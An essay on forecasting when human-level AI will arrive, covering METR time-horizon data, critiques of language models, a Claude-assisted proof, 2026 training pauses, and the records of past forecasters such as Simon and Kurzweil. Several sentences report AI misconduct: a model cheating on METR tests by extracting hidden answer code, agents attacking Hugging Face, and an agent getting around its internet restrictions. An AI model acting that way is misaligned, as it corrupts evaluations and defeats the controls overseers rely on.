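OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. The November update to its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

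| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones. The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the pattern is real, a forecast that depends on reliable AI workers should give a later date than one based on 50% success.

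Developers can sometimes get more reliable results by running a model several times on the same task. If the model succeeds half the time and a program can recognize a correct answer, three independent attempts include at least one success 87.5% of the time. This works for code with good tests, but it works badly for choosing a research direction, where checking an answer may take months. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

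METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and unrepresentative. Naam adds that an expert who knows the field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, which alone would cut the horizon by 3.3 doublings. The usual reply is that a constant error shifts the line without changing its slope. That is true, but this error might grow with the length of the task, since long projects involve more judgment and more knowledge of what colleagues want.

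The longest tasks are the least well measured. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the tests it was using in May. The interval is wide, but its ends are only 3.6 doublings apart, which moves a forecast by about 15 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for claims that progress has recently sped up, because one noisy measurement at the end of a trend line can change its slope.

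Cheating also distorts the scores. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Treating them as failures may understate its ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly, but seems closer to the truth for an employer, who needs the work done as instructed.

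METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The models were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, but the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none. One narrow test can't show when machines will match the human brain, but it suggests that agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do.

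### Whether slow uptake shows missing abilities

If AI systems were nearly as capable as employees, companies should be rushing to hire them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that people who blame the slow spread of technology for companies' limited use of AI are making excuses for models that lack the necessary abilities. He reasons that companies constantly hire people even though new employees take time to become useful, and that an AI worker that could learn the job would be easier to take on than a person.

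The figures give this some support. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

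Firms have other reasons to move slowly, including security, legal liability and old computer systems. Spending suggests faster uptake than surveys do. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. AI companies could also use a superhuman AI researcher themselves, even if no other firm adopted it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Slow uptake is therefore a better argument against a near date for automating all white-collar work than against a near date for automating AI research.

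### LeCun's and Marcus's objections to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information about how the world works, and wants systems that learn to predict the results of their actions from video and other sensory data.

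He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of going irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. This calculation is correct if models can't recover from errors, but that assumption has become less true. Reasoning models often go back and correct mistakes, and agents can run their code and fix it. Models would not complete tasks that take people several hours if every early error ruined the result.

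LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 shows that language models can discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, but a simple game is much easier to understand than a kitchen. The objection matters more for some forecasts than others. An AI system might do excellent research on algorithms while understanding little about physical objects, but a robot needs to understand them well to assemble a model car.

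Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He set this out in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and recommended combining networks with older methods that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. He also objects to METR measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A calculation that takes a person a week may take a computer a second, and a model that completes a long programming task may still fail at something a child finds easy.

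Marcus's prediction about uneven ability fits OpenAI's data well. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. But unevenness doesn't show that progress will stop, and developers have partly taken his advice by letting models write programs and use proof checkers. A forecaster who accepts Marcus's view should expect AI that can do everything to arrive late, and should put less trust in the average score of any index.

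### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude over about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

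Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They also confirmed that the code states the actual Riemann hypothesis, since a computer would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check himself and said he had seen at least three others, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

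Mathematicians have confirmed the proof, but Maynard says no human fully understands it yet. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. The certification covers the original hypothesis but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, which requires publication in a journal and two years of scrutiny.

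The result is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people already know. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think "any human was about to find this", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The result is weaker evidence for human-level AI in 2027, because Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude could use Lean to check immediately whether a step was valid, which is possible in few jobs.

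On the same day, METR published results that differed sharply between checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment. For Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it had added much longer tasks and others that require judgment. Ability on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Practice on checkable problems has so far helped models less with judgment than with mathematics and code, and how soon human-level AI arrives may depend on whether such practice eventually improves judgment as well.

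### What the pauses of 2026 do to the dates

Developers can also delay AI on purpose. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it stopped other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer.

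These pauses were too short and too narrow to change the forecast dates much. GPT-6.2 Astra was already available by late November, so the public waited perhaps a month or two longer for OpenAI's next flagship. Meanwhile, researchers could keep working on algorithms, and competitors could keep training models.

A lasting slowdown would delay a milestone far more than a brief halt. If the milestone is a year away, stopping all work for two weeks delays it by two weeks, but halving the pace of progress delays it by a year. Several governments and companies would probably have to agree to such a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for the industry to pace development, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord that six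 technology companies signed with him that month is voluntary.

The forecast for 2027 explicitly assumes that no such slowdown happens, so an overall prediction must also account for the chance of one. For example, if there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 45%. The two probabilities may also be connected, because stronger evidence that such a system is close gives companies and governments more reason to slow down.

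## How past forecasts have fared

Every published date for human-level AI that had passed by December 2026 was too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The table compares his forecast with the best known of the others. Forecasts of computing speed have fared very differently from forecasts of ability.

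| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Judges mistake a machine for a person 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Ability: came true in 2014 at the earliest |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Ability: failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Ability: failed |
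| Moravec | 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's speed, which he put at 10^13 operations per second | 2010 | Hardware: came true. No machine matched a person's abilities |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | A home computer performs 10^14 operations per second | Before 2030 | Hardware: came true by 2022, at 16 bits |
| Moravec | Late 1990s | Robots that reason as well as people | About 2040 | Open |
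| Kurzweil | 1999 | A supercomputer performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second | 2009 | Hardware: about three years late |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine passes a Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 operations per second | 2020 | Hardware: too high by a factor of a few hundred |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

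Apart from Kurzweil's $1,000 machine, the hardware forecasts were right or off by a few years, while the failed forecasts of ability missed by decades. Simon allowed twenty years, and sixty-one have passed. Moravec's 1988 forecast was right about hardware but wrong about ability. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, and by 2010 a machine that fast cost far less than $10 million, but nobody had software that could make it think like a person.

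### What the collected forecasts show

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, so researchers have also gathered as many forecasts as they could find. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

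That step involves a lot of judgment. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same data, gives the example of two people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could place their forecasts fifty years apart.

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 forecasts gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. The 15 forecasts that had already failed had clustered at similar distances into the future. Armstrong and Sotala considered this only weak evidence for the joke.

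AI Impacts had 65 predictions after removing duplicates, survey averages and some other entries, and adding a few that were missing. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long. If they had all been predicting the same date, the later ones would have expected a shorter wait. However, most of the predictions were made less than twenty years apart, which left little time for such a change to appear. The six oldest forecasts, from before 1980, all predicted shorter waits than the median of thirty years. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%.

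Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, and many people have repeated this. It came from a spreadsheet error. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they had apparently misread a column that recorded how a person had reached a prediction as a column that recorded whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

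| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, though each is small. The difference doesn't show which group knows most. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

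AI Impacts also found that people who answered surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than similar people who made public predictions. People with a surprising view have more reason to announce it, so anyone who hears only public forecasts will tend to hear the early ones.

### Do people predict rescue within their own lifetimes?

Critics have also accused forecasters of picking dates that would save them from death. Pattie Maes of MIT looked up people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched in every case, but nobody kept her data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named the idea the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

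Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that people choose dates for human-level AI to fit their own lifespans. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If people were choosing dates this way, older forecasters should also have predicted much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

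This is good evidence against the law for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it might still hold for uploading or the singularity, which could save a person's life more directly. Kurzweil's 2045 date doesn't fit the law neatly, because he was born in 1948 and would be 97. His forecasts about aging fit better. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to the programmer Dan Luu, he had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029.

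### Kurzweil's scorecards

Kurzweil has published more predictions with specific dates than almost any other futurist. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and several people have graded its predictions.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He rated 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, for a score of 86%. He still cited that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017). Earlier in 2010 he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and claimed success on 102, according to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

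For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second, separately recruited group of volunteers graded more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
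|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not given |

Luu used a different list, so his 7% isn't directly comparable. But the first four rows all show assessments of the same book's predictions for the same year, and the share judged correct ranges from 30% to 94%.

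Part of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, and his evidence included a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk as one of these, and said that multi-core chips would soon raise the total. Rennie complains that if we read the predictions this generously, many had already come true when Kurzweil made them.

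Kurzweil also counts a prediction for 2009 as essentially correct if it came true a year or two late, arguing that he made his predictions by decade. He defends this rule by imagining a machine that fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes in 2033. His vision would still have been right, he says, because his critics think it will take centuries or never happen. The rule is fair for a forecast made thirty years ahead, but much too lenient for one made ten years ahead, because a three-year delay is almost a third of that period.

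A forecaster's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. This scores 50% if graded as two statements, but zero if the whole sentence has to be right. The difference grows as predictions get longer. If a prediction has four independent parts and each has a 70% chance of being right, all four are right only 24% of the time.

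The volunteers may have made mistakes too, since some probably didn't know about products that existed in 2009 but weren't popular. Even so, their scores seem closer to the truth than Kurzweil's own, because they had less at stake and two separate groups put him below 50%. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

These percentages don't measure skill, because some predictions are much easier than others. In the 2019 set, the volunteers gave the best marks to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. Five statements about virtual reality and convincing remote presence were marked false by everyone who graded them. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, and had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation.

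Kurzweil's errors don't fit a uniform ten-year delay or a doubling of his timelines. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. He counted his forecast of self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. Some readers think he is basically right but early. If everything arrives ten years late, a machine will pass the Turing test in 2039 and the singularity will come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the dates are 2059 and 2085.

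### The bet on a Turing test

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor leaves much less room for interpretation. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. They staked $20,000 in 2002, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each hold text conversations with one computer and three people, and spend two hours on each. That makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then pass in two ways:

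- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the people.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If no judge could tell a machine from a person, the rankings would be random, and the machine would finish in the top half of the four candidates about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favor. A perfect imitation could therefore easily fail a single trial. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

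The tests machines have passed so far were much easier. In 2014 the organizers of an event in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats, which technically fulfilled Turing's 1950 forecast. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil didn't claim the money and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

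Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a better experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew a lot of internet slang, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they did so 36% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions.

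This shows that ordinary people can't reliably spot a well-instructed language model in a short chat. It is weak evidence about the bet, in which each conversation lasts 24 times as long. ELIZA's score also suggests that many judges didn't ask difficult questions. In two hours, a determined judge could teach the candidate an invented game and see whether it improves, or ask about something it said ninety minutes earlier.

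On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have together given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. The result will be only a rough guide to human-level AI, whoever wins. To pass, a machine has to hide what it does better than people, such as answering instantly in forty languages. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might fail by seeming too clever, and one that passes might still be unable to learn an office job.

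### Forecasts that were too cautious

Since about 2021, forecasters who predicted scores on AI tests have mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting too little progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks in the summer of 2021, and the forecasters underestimated language models on two of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. The other two benchmarks tested image and video recognition, and those forecasts were within four points of the actual scores, with one slightly too high.

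The Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel appears among the current forecasts, found the same error in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters and AI experts gave probabilities for how well AI would do by 2025. When the institute checked the results, it turned out that both groups had considered the actual outcomes unlikely:

| What happened by 2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
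|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters, who have the best general record of forecasting, did worst here. That might be because they usually assume slow change, which works well for elections and wars. The olympiad result also surprised people who followed AI closely. Paul Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

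One reason for such errors may be that test scores don't rise at the same rate as the underlying skill. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 60% of the time solves about 8% of such problems. Improving to 87% per step raises that to about 50%. A forecaster who watches only the final score sees little progress at first and then a sudden jump.

Individual forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. Two years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Bryan Caplan had the best score of anyone Luu assessed, 100%. He earned it by betting against other people's rash predictions, an approach that works well until something changes quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would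 get As on at least five of six of them before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show how hard it is to predict an advance that needs a new idea. They remarked that the problem's age "hints that it probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". They were right that the date was unpredictable, and Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis fourteen years later.

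In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's model contained a related error, the assumption that algorithms would improve far more slowly than they did. This is reason to suspect, but not proof, that the panel's median date for AGI is too late. Models have repeatedly improved faster on tests than in ordinary work, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about next year's test scores and still be right about the decade in which machines can do everything.

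### Grading *AI 2027*

Some recent forecasts have been too cautious, but at least one has so far been too aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and much more capable systems by the end of that year. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The actual figure was about 75%.

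The scenario allows 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, which moves the date to about March 2028. The grading was useful because the forecasters, though marking their own work as Kurzweil did, published a result that counted against them.

It is also slightly unfair to grade a scenario, because it has to describe one particular course of events, and Kokotajlo's own median when this one appeared was 2028. Since then, METR's report on Anthropic has led the group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all. If that happens, AI will have made up most of its delay relative to the scenario in under two years; otherwise, the group will have been too early with 2027 twice.

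### What a track record can show

Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that passes must be wrong, however good the forecasters are. The failure of every past date therefore does not show that the present ones will fail too. Suppose 100 people made forecasts in 2005, with dates spread evenly from 2010 to 2060, and human-level AI will really arrive in 2035. By the end of 2026, about a third of the dates have passed, all of them wrong. Several of the remaining forecasts are almost exactly right, but nobody can yet tell which ones.

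The failures still provide some evidence. Suppose all we knew was that researchers had been trying since 1956, for 70 years, without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, gives the chance of success within the next *n* years as *n* ÷ (71 + *n*). That is 1.4% for the next year and 21% by the end of 2045. Anyone who gives a much higher figure needs other evidence, such as the recent growth in what models can do. The rule's estimate is probably too low, because it gives a year in the 1960s, when a few dozen people worked on computers slower than a modern watch, the same weight as a year of today's spending.

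The forecasts that people remember make the overall record harder to judge. Writers quote Simon because he was so wrong, and admirers quote Kurzweil on chess because he was nearly right. Even careful studies can select forecasts by fame. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, which is a good way to study arguments but can't give a success rate. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by commissioning a review of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction and not for predicting correctly. Luu took his futurists from someone else's list and found that all of them had poor records.

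Armstrong and Sotala think the underlying problem is a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, but somebody who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait that long to find out. Forecasts of next year's test scores can be checked much sooner, and the results have already shown that superforecasters were too cautious about language models. The forecasts for 2027 will be nearly as quick to check. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 may not be settled for another nineteen years.
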